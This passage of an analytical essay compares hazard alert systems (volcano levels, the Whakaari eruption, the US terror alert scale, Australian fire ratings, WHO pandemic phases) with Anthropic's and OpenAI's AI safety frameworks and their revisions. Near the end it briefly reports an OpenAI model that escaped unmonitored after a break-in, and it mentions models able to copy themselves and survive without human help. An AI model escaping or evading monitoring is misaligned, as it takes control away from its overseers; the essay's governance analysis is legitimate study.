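Fearnley concludes that scientists and officials should discuss the consequences together, since those consequences affect the level anyway. Papale draws the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. One clear advantage of Papale's proposal is that a published probability can later be compared with events, whereas nobody can check how much of a level came from the volcano and how much from worry about blame. But the proposal would not remove that worry, and scientists who fear blame can shade a probability too.

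Indonesia ties its alert levels directly to protective measures. *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* credits this practice with saving many tens of thousands of lives over several decades. About 200,000 people lived in Agung's hazard zones. The observatory raised the alert to its highest level in September 2017, and about 140,000 people left. When it lowered the level in late October, Agung had not erupted, and the evacuation looked like a false alarm until the volcano erupted on 21 November.

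### Whakaari at level 2

New Zealand's volcanic alert levels run from 0 to 5, and levels 3 to 5 mean that an eruption is under way, so level 2 is the highest available before an eruption. On 18 November 2019 the research institute GNS Science raised Whakaari, also called White Island, from level 1 to level 2 for "moderate to heightened" unrest. Tour companies kept taking visitors to the crater, and on 9 December the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island. RNZ reports that the eruption killed 22 people and seriously injured 25.

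Level 2 correctly described the volcano, but a tour guide could not tell from it whether to land. According to New Zealand's published table, an eruption can happen at any level, so even level 1 did not mean the crater was safe. In a bulletin six days before the eruption, GNS Science added that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors. That statement was closer to safety advice than the level was, and visitors could easily have found it more reassuring.

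The scale also included no rule about who should close the island. The Buttle family owned it through a trust, and their company, Whakaari Management, licensed the tours. No local council had authority over the island. The decision to continue the tours therefore fell mainly to businesses that earned money from them.

The workplace regulator, WorkSafe, charged 13 parties. According to *Landowners*, a legal commentary, six pleaded guilty and six others had their charges dismissed. GNS Science pleaded guilty, but its charge concerned the safety of helicopter pilots it had hired, not the alert level. Whakaari Management went to trial. In October 2023, Judge Thomas convicted it of failing in its duty as a business that manages or controls a workplace, and dismissed a second charge (*WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited*, 2023). The court fined the company NZ$1.045 million and ordered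 it to pay victims NZ$4.88 million.

The High Court quashed that conviction in February 2025, finding that as a matter of law the company did not manage or control the workplace where the tours took place (Courts of New Zealand, *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, 2025). According to the law firm Russell McVeagh, the court also found that the company would have done enough even if it had owed visitors the duty. More than five years after the eruption, two courts had disagreed about whether the company that let people onto the island was responsible for their safety there. When an alert level doesn't trigger any required action, it leaves open who is responsible for safety until something goes wrong.

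### A terror alert that never came down

The US Homeland Security Advisory System had a different fault, because the public could not find out what its levels meant. President George W. Bush created it in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. It had five colour-coded levels: green (Low), blue (Guarded), yellow (Elevated), orange (High) and red (Severe). The presidential directive listed factors to consider, such as how credible and specific a threat was, but the government did not publish what evidence separated yellow from orange, and it kept most of the intelligence behind each change secret.

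In nine years the national level never fell to blue or green. It moved between yellow and orange, and the only red alert, in August 2006, applied to flights from Britain. Incentives explain much of this, since officials would face severe criticism if they lowered the level before an attack but hardly any if they left it at yellow for another year. The volcanologists who kept levels raised for too long had the same incentive, but outsiders could at least look at their earthquake records.

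Secrecy also made it hard to refute suspicions of political influence. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in a 2009 memoir that cabinet colleagues had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 presidential election. The level did not change, and other officials denied any political motive. The public could not judge who was right because it had no published criteria to compare with the evidence.

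In July 2009, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano ordered a task force to review the system. The task force found that it worked reasonably well for police and other institutions, which received more detail, but that it communicated poorly with the public and had lost much of the public's confidence. Members disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but agreed that any system should have fewer levels and that the government should have to justify keeping an alert in place rather than lowering it.

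The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours in April 2011 with two kinds of alert, Elevated for a credible threat and Imminent for one that was also specific and close at hand. Each alert would describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed and advise people what to do. It would also expire on a stated date unless the department renewed it, which countered the incentive to leave alerts in place. But the department set the threshold for an alert so high that it had issued none by December 2015, when it added a lower tier of bulletins for general threats.

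### Whether false alarms destroy trust

Officials often cite the fear of false alarms as a reason to wait. They worry that people who shelter from several tornadoes that never come will ignore the next warning. Researchers have tested this belief in several ways, and their results conflict.

The strongest evidence that frequent false alarms increase casualties comes from the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who in 2009 studied US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared casualties across regions with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turned out to be false), controlling for other influences such as the tornado's strength and the time of day. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

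These effects are large, and casualties are a better measure than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms may differ in ways their model did not include, such as the quality of their shelters or how easily residents can see a storm coming.

A 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn avoids this problem. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated before a frost cost much more ($1,000 and $6,000 in a 2012 version of the task). Different groups received advice with different rates of false alarms. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the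 advice. When participants were also given the probability of frost, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

The very low false alarm rate probably did harm because advice can avoid nearly all false alarms only by missing some frosts. The result suggests that an agency gains little by cutting a few false alarms, and that explaining the uncertainty helps more. However, the participants risked play money on dozens of simulated nights, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a family would decide whether to leave home.

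Surveys have found weaker effects. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in 1996. Many residents later felt that the evacuations for Bertha in July had been unnecessary, but this had little influence on whether they left for Fran in September. In a study published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States about tornado warnings. The false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether the person would take shelter. Respondents also overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratio where they lived.

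Together, these studies are consistent with false alarms gradually reducing compliance, but they do not support the claim that false alarms destroy trust. Even a gradual loss of compliance could lead to deaths if the tornado estimates are right. A sensible agency would count that loss as one harm of a false alarm and compare it with the harm of a miss.

It is uncertain how well this research carries over to AI. Forecasters can tell within an hour whether a tornado warning was false, but a company that restricts a model may never learn whether the restriction was necessary. One early case looked like a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because of possible misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. Some researchers dismissed the original warning as publicity. Nobody has measured whether such episodes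 make people take later warnings less seriously.

### When to act on a small probability

Decision-makers can compare the two kinds of error with the cost-loss rule. It says to act when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection would prevent:

act if p > C ÷ L

Suppose evacuating a valley costs $2 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if the volcano erupted. The threshold for evacuating is then 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, so officials should evacuate if the chance of eruption is 10%. Over 100 such occasions, they would spend $200 million on evacuations and prevent $500 million of harm in ten eruptions. The policy would be $300 million better than doing nothing, even though 90 of the evacuations would be false alarms.

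The same calculation can account for lost trust. If past false alarms led 40% of residents to stay home, an evacuation might prevent only $30 million of harm. If it cost the same, the threshold for evacuating would rise to 6.7%. Officials should still evacuate at a probability of 10%, but no longer at 5%.

The rule depends on probabilities that match how often events happen. If the threshold is 1%, mistaking a 2% chance for 0.5% reverses the decision. *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (2026) measured the economic value of its forecasts across different ratios of cost to loss. A less well-calibrated version of the system lost some of its value where protection cost little compared with the harm, the range that matters most for saving lives.

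AI developers can't calibrate their probabilities against past catastrophes, but they can use the rule in reverse. A company that declines to add a $20 million safeguard against a $10 billion loss is implicitly claiming that the chance of needing it is below 0.2%, assuming the safeguard would work. Outsiders can ask what evidence supports a figure that low.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

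Neither company separates the people who set the level from the people who decide what to do about it. The table compares the two companies with three volcano systems.

| System | Who assesses the evidence | Who sets the level | Who decides on action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US volcanoes | Observatory scientists | The observatory's scientist in charge | Civil authorities |
| Italian volcanoes | Observatories and an expert commission | Department of Civil Protection | Department of Civil Protection |
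| Japanese volcanoes | Japan Meteorological Agency | Japan Meteorological Agency | The level specifies the measures |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The group, subject to company leadership | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names |

At Anthropic, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust need to approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily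 on the argument that other developers' models make the world about as dangerous anyway.

The exception is sensible, because executives under competitive pressure will find that argument especially attractive. It also shows how much the ordinary procedure relies on two people. The Responsible Scaling Officer helps approve releases, interprets the policy in doubtful cases and receives complaints about violations. Staff can take a complaint to someone else, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

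OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited independence from the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The chair makes any final decision for the group, but the leadership can overrule the group or decide without it. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The group tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These rules date from April 2025, before OpenAI began rewriting the framework.

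Papale's objection to mixing the two roles applies more strongly to these companies than to volcanologists. A chief executive who decides whether a model is dangerous also answers for the company's revenue, whereas an observatory scientist who worries about the cost of an evacuation does not profit if the town stays open. But executives who make both decisions can act quickly, and nobody can claim later, as the parties did after Whakaari, that the decision belonged to someone else.

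### What outside reviewers can see and stop

Anthropic's rules give outside reviewers fairly generous access. Reviewers receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. They then have 30 days to write a public assessment, and they may criticise the company freely as long as they reveal no confidential information. They cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff.

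But the policy gives reviewers no power to block a release, and it often doesn't require a review. A review is compulsory only when two conditions are met. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has found to meet its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must leave out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Because reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, their comments can arrive after the company has acted. A separate annual review by an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

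OpenAI promises less. It will have outsiders test a model's abilities if it decides that the model needs deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". It can also choose to ask outsiders to test its safeguards or give an opinion on the evidence. In practice it has gone further, for example by letting Irregular and Apollo Research test Astra. Still, outside testers who depend on an invitation have reason to avoid offending the company.

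Reviewers' main power at either company is public criticism. It can matter, since METR's published doubts about Anthropic's research threshold reached customers, staff and legislators. But it works only if people read it and are willing to act, whereas a fire chief can declare a ban without persuading anyone.

### The commercial cost of a high rating

A high rating can be expensive for a developer. Astra's rating led OpenAI to limit the model's advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The rating therefore restricted one of the products OpenAI most wanted to sell. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release came in stages, beginning with organisations in an access programme, while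 paying ChatGPT customers waited some days.

Delay hurts a company more when a rival keeps going. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings while taking different positions on slowing down. Investors might value caution, but they can measure lost sales in a quarter more easily than an accident that didn't happen.

The cost-loss rule shows how a company's financial interest can affect its judgement even when everyone is honest. Suppose safeguards cost a company $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm to society. They are worth having for society if the chance of that harm is above 0.5%. If the company expects to pay for only 2% of the damage, or $200 million, they are worth buying for the company only if the chance is above 25%. Between 0.5% and 25%, the safeguards are worthwhile for the public but not for the company.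 Making the company liable for the damage would narrow this gap, as would giving the decision to someone who doesn't work for the company.

A high rating also has some commercial value, so companies do not always have an incentive to rate their models low. A company that announces that its model can break into hardened systems is telling customers that the model is very capable. Because the safeguards are the expensive part, a company could gain by declaring a high level and doing little about it. Outsiders therefore have reason to examine the safeguards at least as closely as the label.

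### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

In May 2025, Anthropic accepted some of these drawbacks by applying its stronger ASL-3 protections without establishing that they were required. Its policy at the time reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring staff to show that a model was far enough below every capability threshold before releasing it under the existing ASL-2 protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether staff had shown this. If staff had not, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the ASL-3 protections, and check that the model didn't need ASL-4.

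The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% on the graders' scale, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. The trial was small and tested written plans, not laboratory work, so it did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could no longer make the case that the model was below the threshold, as it had for every earlier model.

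Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with the ASL-3 protections and called the step precautionary and provisional. Separate AI classifiers checked conversations in real time and blocked a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic also made the model's files harder to steal by limiting how fast data could leave its systems and requiring two people to approve some kinds of access. It concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, could stay at ASL-2.

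Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that handle the model's files. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people getting past the model's filters, and that a few employees able to steal the model added little to it. The argument is plausible for biological weapons, but the company relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it.

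The cost-loss rule supports the precaution. A pandemic could kill millions of people, and filters for a narrow set of topics are a small burden by comparison, so even a small chance that the model was over the threshold justified them. Conclusive trials would have taken months, during which the model would have been either unavailable or less protected. Anthropic also wanted to find the faults in its new protections before it was certain that it needed them. OpenAI has followed the same reasoning. It treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025 without definitive evidence, and by December it was assuming that new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI*. It acted on the same basis in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

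The objection is that such decisions blur what a level means. After May 2025, "ASL-3" could apply to a model that helps people make weapons or to one whose makers were unsure whether it did. A government deciding how urgently to prepare for AI-assisted attacks needs to know which is true. Precaution can also remove the pressure to find out, because a company that has already installed the safeguards gains little from an expensive trial. If every later model gets the same label, people will learn as little from it as they did from yellow in the terror alert system.

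Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had used "ASL" for a set of protections, not for the model, so applying ASL-3 was not an official claim that Opus 4 was dangerous. But that distinction is easy to miss in a news headline, and it leaves the public with no label for what the company found about the model.

The rule to act when in doubt also becomes harder to follow at higher levels. In May 2025 Anthropic had ASL-3 protections ready, but its policy had not yet described what ASL-4 would require for weapons. If it had been unable to rule out the next threshold, it would have had to apply safeguards that nobody had specified. A company in that position has a strong reason to conclude that its doubts are small.

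Developers could keep the precaution and lose much less information by publishing the finding separately from the safeguards. A company might announce that it has applied the stronger protections but has not confirmed the ability, name the trial that would settle the question, and say when it will report the result. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, announcing its doubt on 7 August and its finding on 1 September. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might adjust the protections if the model proved below the threshold, but it set no date for an answer.

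## How scales are revised

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it had to meet it. Public agencies also change their scales at awkward moments, and outsiders must judge whether an agency made the change because it learned something or to protect itself. Australian fire agencies added a level to their scale within months of a disaster in 2009 but took 13 years to replace the scale's formula. The World Health Organization (WHO) edited a web page during an outbreak the same year and faced two years of suspicion. Since 2023, Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, and OpenAI has issued two versions of its own.

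### From wooden sticks to Code Red

In the 1930s, foresters in Western Australia judged fire danger from hazard sticks, wooden dowels whose moisture showed how readily a fire would start and spread. McArthur's 1958 forest tables instead rated how hard a fire would be to put out. They had six classes, from Nil (the fire would not spread) to Extreme. According to Hollis and colleagues, he later turned these into classes of fire danger that depended only on the weather, so forecasters could issue them in advance. Fire agencies came to rely on the ratings for fire bans, staffing and public warnings as well.

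The system seemed adequate for about three decades. After the Black Saturday fires of February 2009, a national taskforce on bushfire warnings added the Catastrophic level, which Victoria called Code Red, and raised the index values at which the existing ratings began. The new ratings were in use the following summer, before Victoria's royal commission published its final report in July 2010.

This quick revision made the ratings harder to compare over time. A day with an index of 60 was Extreme in 2008 but only Severe in 2010. Since 2022, 60 has been Extreme again, but on a different index. Anyone who counted Extreme days across those years could wrongly attribute the effects of these revisions to a change in the climate.

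The taskforce also did not change the calculation. Researchers later studied how fire weather relates to house losses, but Hollis and colleagues report that McArthur's fixed formula had no way to incorporate the findings. Fire agencies had not agreed on what a fire at a given index value should look like, so they could not gradually improve the system by comparing forecasts with actual fires.

### Thirteen years to replace a formula

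In 2014, emergency management officials and ministers agreed that the whole approach needed a review. A study the next year, involving scientists and fire agencies from every state and territory, listed six things a new system should cover: weather, fuel, fire behaviour, the likelihood of ignition, the capacity to fight fires and the impact on people and property. The New South Wales Rural Fire Service and the Bureau of Meteorology began building a prototype in 2017 and tested it against McArthur's system that summer. Ministers endorsed it in October 2018. The agencies then spent almost four years on the remaining parts, including a tool for updating the vegetation maps, before the system launched in September 2022.

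The designers built the AFDRS in modules to make the next revision easier. If researchers develop a better model of spinifex fires, for example, the agencies can adopt it without changing the forest model. The agencies have already used this flexibility. Hollis and colleagues say that the agencies modified the prototype to make it more accurate and to suit the public ratings. In grassland they raised the threshold for Extreme, so a fire of 16,000 kilowatts per metre moved from the second-highest category to High. More than a year after the launch, the project team was still reviewing the system's performance and fixing problems.

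Frequent small corrections are better than waiting for another disaster, but they are easier to miss. A changed number in a conversion table would get far less public attention than a new sign did in 2009.

### Nineteen years of weather under the new ratings

Before the launch, researchers could check how often each level would have occurred in the past. Sauvage, Fox-Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Australian Fire Danger Rating System Research Prototype*, ran the prototype on reconstructed hourly weather from January 2000 to February 2019. They combined the weather with vegetation maps, satellite estimates of grass dryness, and records of when each area last burned. They recorded the highest daily rating for each 1.5-kilometre square.

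They also said that, in a sensible result, most places would have low ratings most of the time and the top category, 6, would be very rare. Any departure from this pattern would prompt a review of the system.

The results broadly fitted. The researchers mapped the 99th percentile of each square's daily ratings. To appear in the top colour, a square had to reach Category 6 on roughly 70 of about 7,000 days, or nearly four days a year. The few that did were mostly pine plantations, along with windy grassland on the south-east coast of the Gulf of Carpentaria.

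Pine may be rated too high. Its fire model was the most sensitive of the eight, and the prototype overrated three of the five pine observations in the 2017–18 trial, though five is a very small sample.

Other oddities came from the data, not the fires. The month of peak danger changed abruptly at the border between Western Australia and the Northern Territory because the two sides had slightly different settings for spinifex. In mallee-heath, danger seemed to peak at 11 p.m. only because the software started each new day at that hour. Sauvage and colleagues could spot these faults because they knew state borders do not affect how fires behave.

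The reconstructed weather data slightly underestimate strong winds, so the true number of dangerous days was probably higher. The exercise tested how often the system would assign each level, but not whether the rating would be right on a given day. It also used the prototype, whose categories differ from those the public now sees.

### WHO and the meaning of "pandemic"

In April 2009, as a new H1N1 influenza virus spread from North America, WHO was using a six-phase scale. Under its latest guidance, Phase 5 meant sustained community spread in at least two countries of one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required such spread in another region. Neither phase depended on how many people died.

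A page on WHO's website, however, described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase on 4 May, after a journalist asked how a fairly mild outbreak could qualify. It declared Phase 6 on 11 June, when countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases and 144 deaths.

The declaration was worth a lot of money to drug companies, because some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at Phase 6. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused the companies of influencing WHO to raise the alarm. In June 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write earlier WHO guidance had received money from makers of influenza drugs. WHO had also kept secret who sat on the committee that advised it on the phases.

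In May 2011, an independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. Work on the phases had begun well before the outbreak, and the formal definition had not required severe illness. But the committee criticized WHO for changing the web page without notice or explanation, which made a correction look like a secret change of definition. It also called for simpler phases and a separate measure of severity.

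The finding about influence is credible because WHO rewrote the phases before the outbreak started, so it could not have been tailoring them to it. The edit to the web page is harder to defend. Even if it only brought the page into line with the official definition, WHO made it in the weeks when the definition mattered most and told nobody. In 2013 WHO reduced the six phases to four and advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

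### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic records its revisions in a public changelog, so outsiders can follow them more easily than they could follow WHO's web pages.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with AI Safety Levels and a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Dropped fixed tests and allowed more time between full assessments |
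| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews |
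| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again; changed the rules for Risk Reports |

Some of the changes reflect practical experience. At first, Anthropic had to assess its models fully every three months. It found that this schedule led staff to prioritize frequent tests over better ones, so version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy changed the interval to six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety margin because researchers could not yet predict how large it should be.

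Version 2.0 also reduced the response required for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The first policy would have required ASL-3 protections for such a model. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level the first policy had described, was not dangerous enough to need them, so reaching that level would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation.

Other revisions lowered a threshold in one respect and raised it in another. Anthropic's version 3.0 described new weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while version 3.3 also covers weapons that could only match that damage. But the older threshold required only that a model "significantly help" a capable team, and the newer one requires it to replace a scarce expert. Readers can't tell from the changelog whether the policy became stricter, because Anthropic says there only that the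 revision tracks the danger better.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic had described its old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy drops that commitment. It also removes radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds and merges two thresholds for automated research into one. The lower of the two had applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

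The rewrite also introduced the separate lists for Anthropic and the industry. It moved protection against model theft by a hostile state to the industry list. Anthropic added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress on these goals and says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, since models could pass most quick biology tests without clearly being dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and were not stepping in as models approached the thresholds. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that its own strictest security standard, meant to stop top-priority attacks by the most capable states,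 was not currently possible. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund's summary, he accepts that moving away from an implied duty to pause is the biggest change, stresses how much effort even the ASL-3 protections took, and considers sufficient regulation unlikely. Anthropic believes that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

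Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used an escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

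Their objections are still substantial. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and a report that admits high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Some critics say they lost trust in Anthropic because it let people believe the pause was binding when a footnote allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

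Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for security against hostile states, since that security may need government help. It is weaker for the lower research threshold. Anthropic had promised that once a model reached that threshold, it would write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A company can write such a case whatever its rivals do. The Risk Reports may contain some of the same information, but there is no longer a separate warning that a model has reached the lower threshold. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the remaining, higher threshold, it had not announced when its models passed the lower one.

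Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, nine months after dropping its commitment to do so. That change did not prevent the pause, but the company now uses its own judgement to decide when one is needed.

### OpenAI's rewrite and the missing third version

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, notes that the framework set up a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group. The framework had four levels, and OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower.

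Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in its decisions. It also set five criteria for the harms it would track: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

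Persuasion did not fit these criteria, so OpenAI removed it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions.

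The criteria are reasonable for weapons, but they leave out harms that build up slowly. A campaign that gradually destroyed trust in elections might kill nobody directly and have no clear financial cost. GPT-4o had also received its highest rating for persuasion. But OpenAI had not publicly rated any model High in that category, so the old rule was not yet blocking a release when the company dropped it.

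OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but that did not happen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that the responses to Critical were still unspecified. The April 2025 text was still in force on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and OpenAI used it for its firm finding on 1 September. So OpenAI was working out what Critical required while it already had a model that might be at that level.

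On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, and that the company denied its new safety measures were simply a reaction to the break-in. But the incident had exposed a gap, since OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. By Pachocki's account in Constantin's report, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

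According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised revision by early December 2026. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning its safety documents for training runs. On 18 November it described its current safeguards but did not announce a new version. OpenAI has changed its practice considerably since August, so the published framework no longer fully describes how the company handles its most dangerous models.

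### What rivals' behaviour permits

Both companies have also written clauses that link their safeguards to what competitors do.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic 2.0 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and would urge the US government to act |
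| OpenAI 2 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic 3.0 and later | Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | Must delay if it can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic 3.0 and later | All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | Must match them, and delay until it does |

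OpenAI sets four conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The second condition may be easy to meet in the cases the clause covers. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help adds less danger. The last condition gives little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of harmful requests and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could block only 61% and still be more protective, so the main limit on lowering its safeguards is the judgement about overall risk.

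Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other evidence, the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless, but now begins with weaker ones and must strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its rivals are all careful. Neither condition is met in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which case it is in. Under a further clause, it should make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that costs about the same, but it need not delay a release to do so.

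Fire agencies have no equivalent clause. If South Australia failed to ban fires on a Catastrophic day, Victoria would have no reason to relax its own ban.

### When a threshold is close

The fire agencies and the two companies differ most in how many people must agree to a change and how they compare the new scale with the old.

| | AFDRS | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ministers, with fire agencies from every state and territory | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes; company leadership decides |
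| Notice | Almost four years from approval to launch | Publication no later than the day a change takes effect | Version 2 dated and announced on the same day |
| Comparison of old and new | Both systems rated the same fires | A changelog | A change log |

AI companies couldn't wait four years, because a framework would be out of date before it took effect. But the need for speed doesn't explain the last row of the table. Neither company appears to have published ratings of the same models under its old and new thresholds, although a developer can test a stored model again. Fire researchers had to reconstruct old weather to see how their new system would have behaved.

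Without such a comparison, outsiders have to judge late changes by their timing. Fifty-two days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests. It narrowed the security standard 44 days later, eight days before the activation. It revised the research threshold in July 2026, about four months before declaring that threshold met. OpenAI announced its rewrite 11 days after it could not rule out Critical.

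One explanation is that people learn what a threshold means only when they have to apply it. Until AI tools began to speed up research, nobody had to decide whether faster research would count if it didn't lead to faster progress. The July revision narrowed the research threshold by ruling out that case, yet Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November. A company that only wanted to avoid the label would have had little reason to do that. Some late changes also placed more demands on the company, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring in August and the Trust's new power to request outside reviews.

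The less generous explanation is that a company notices the flaws in a rule once the rule becomes burdensome. This fits the two changes of spring 2025 better, since both reduced what Anthropic had to do just before a demanding step. Anthropic's reasons for them may still have been sound, as WHO's were for correcting its web page. But reviewers could check WHO's correction against a definition written before the outbreak, whereas Anthropic's exemption for insiders was new. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt in May 2025 by stating whether its protections for Claude Opus 4 would also have met the security standard it had just replaced.
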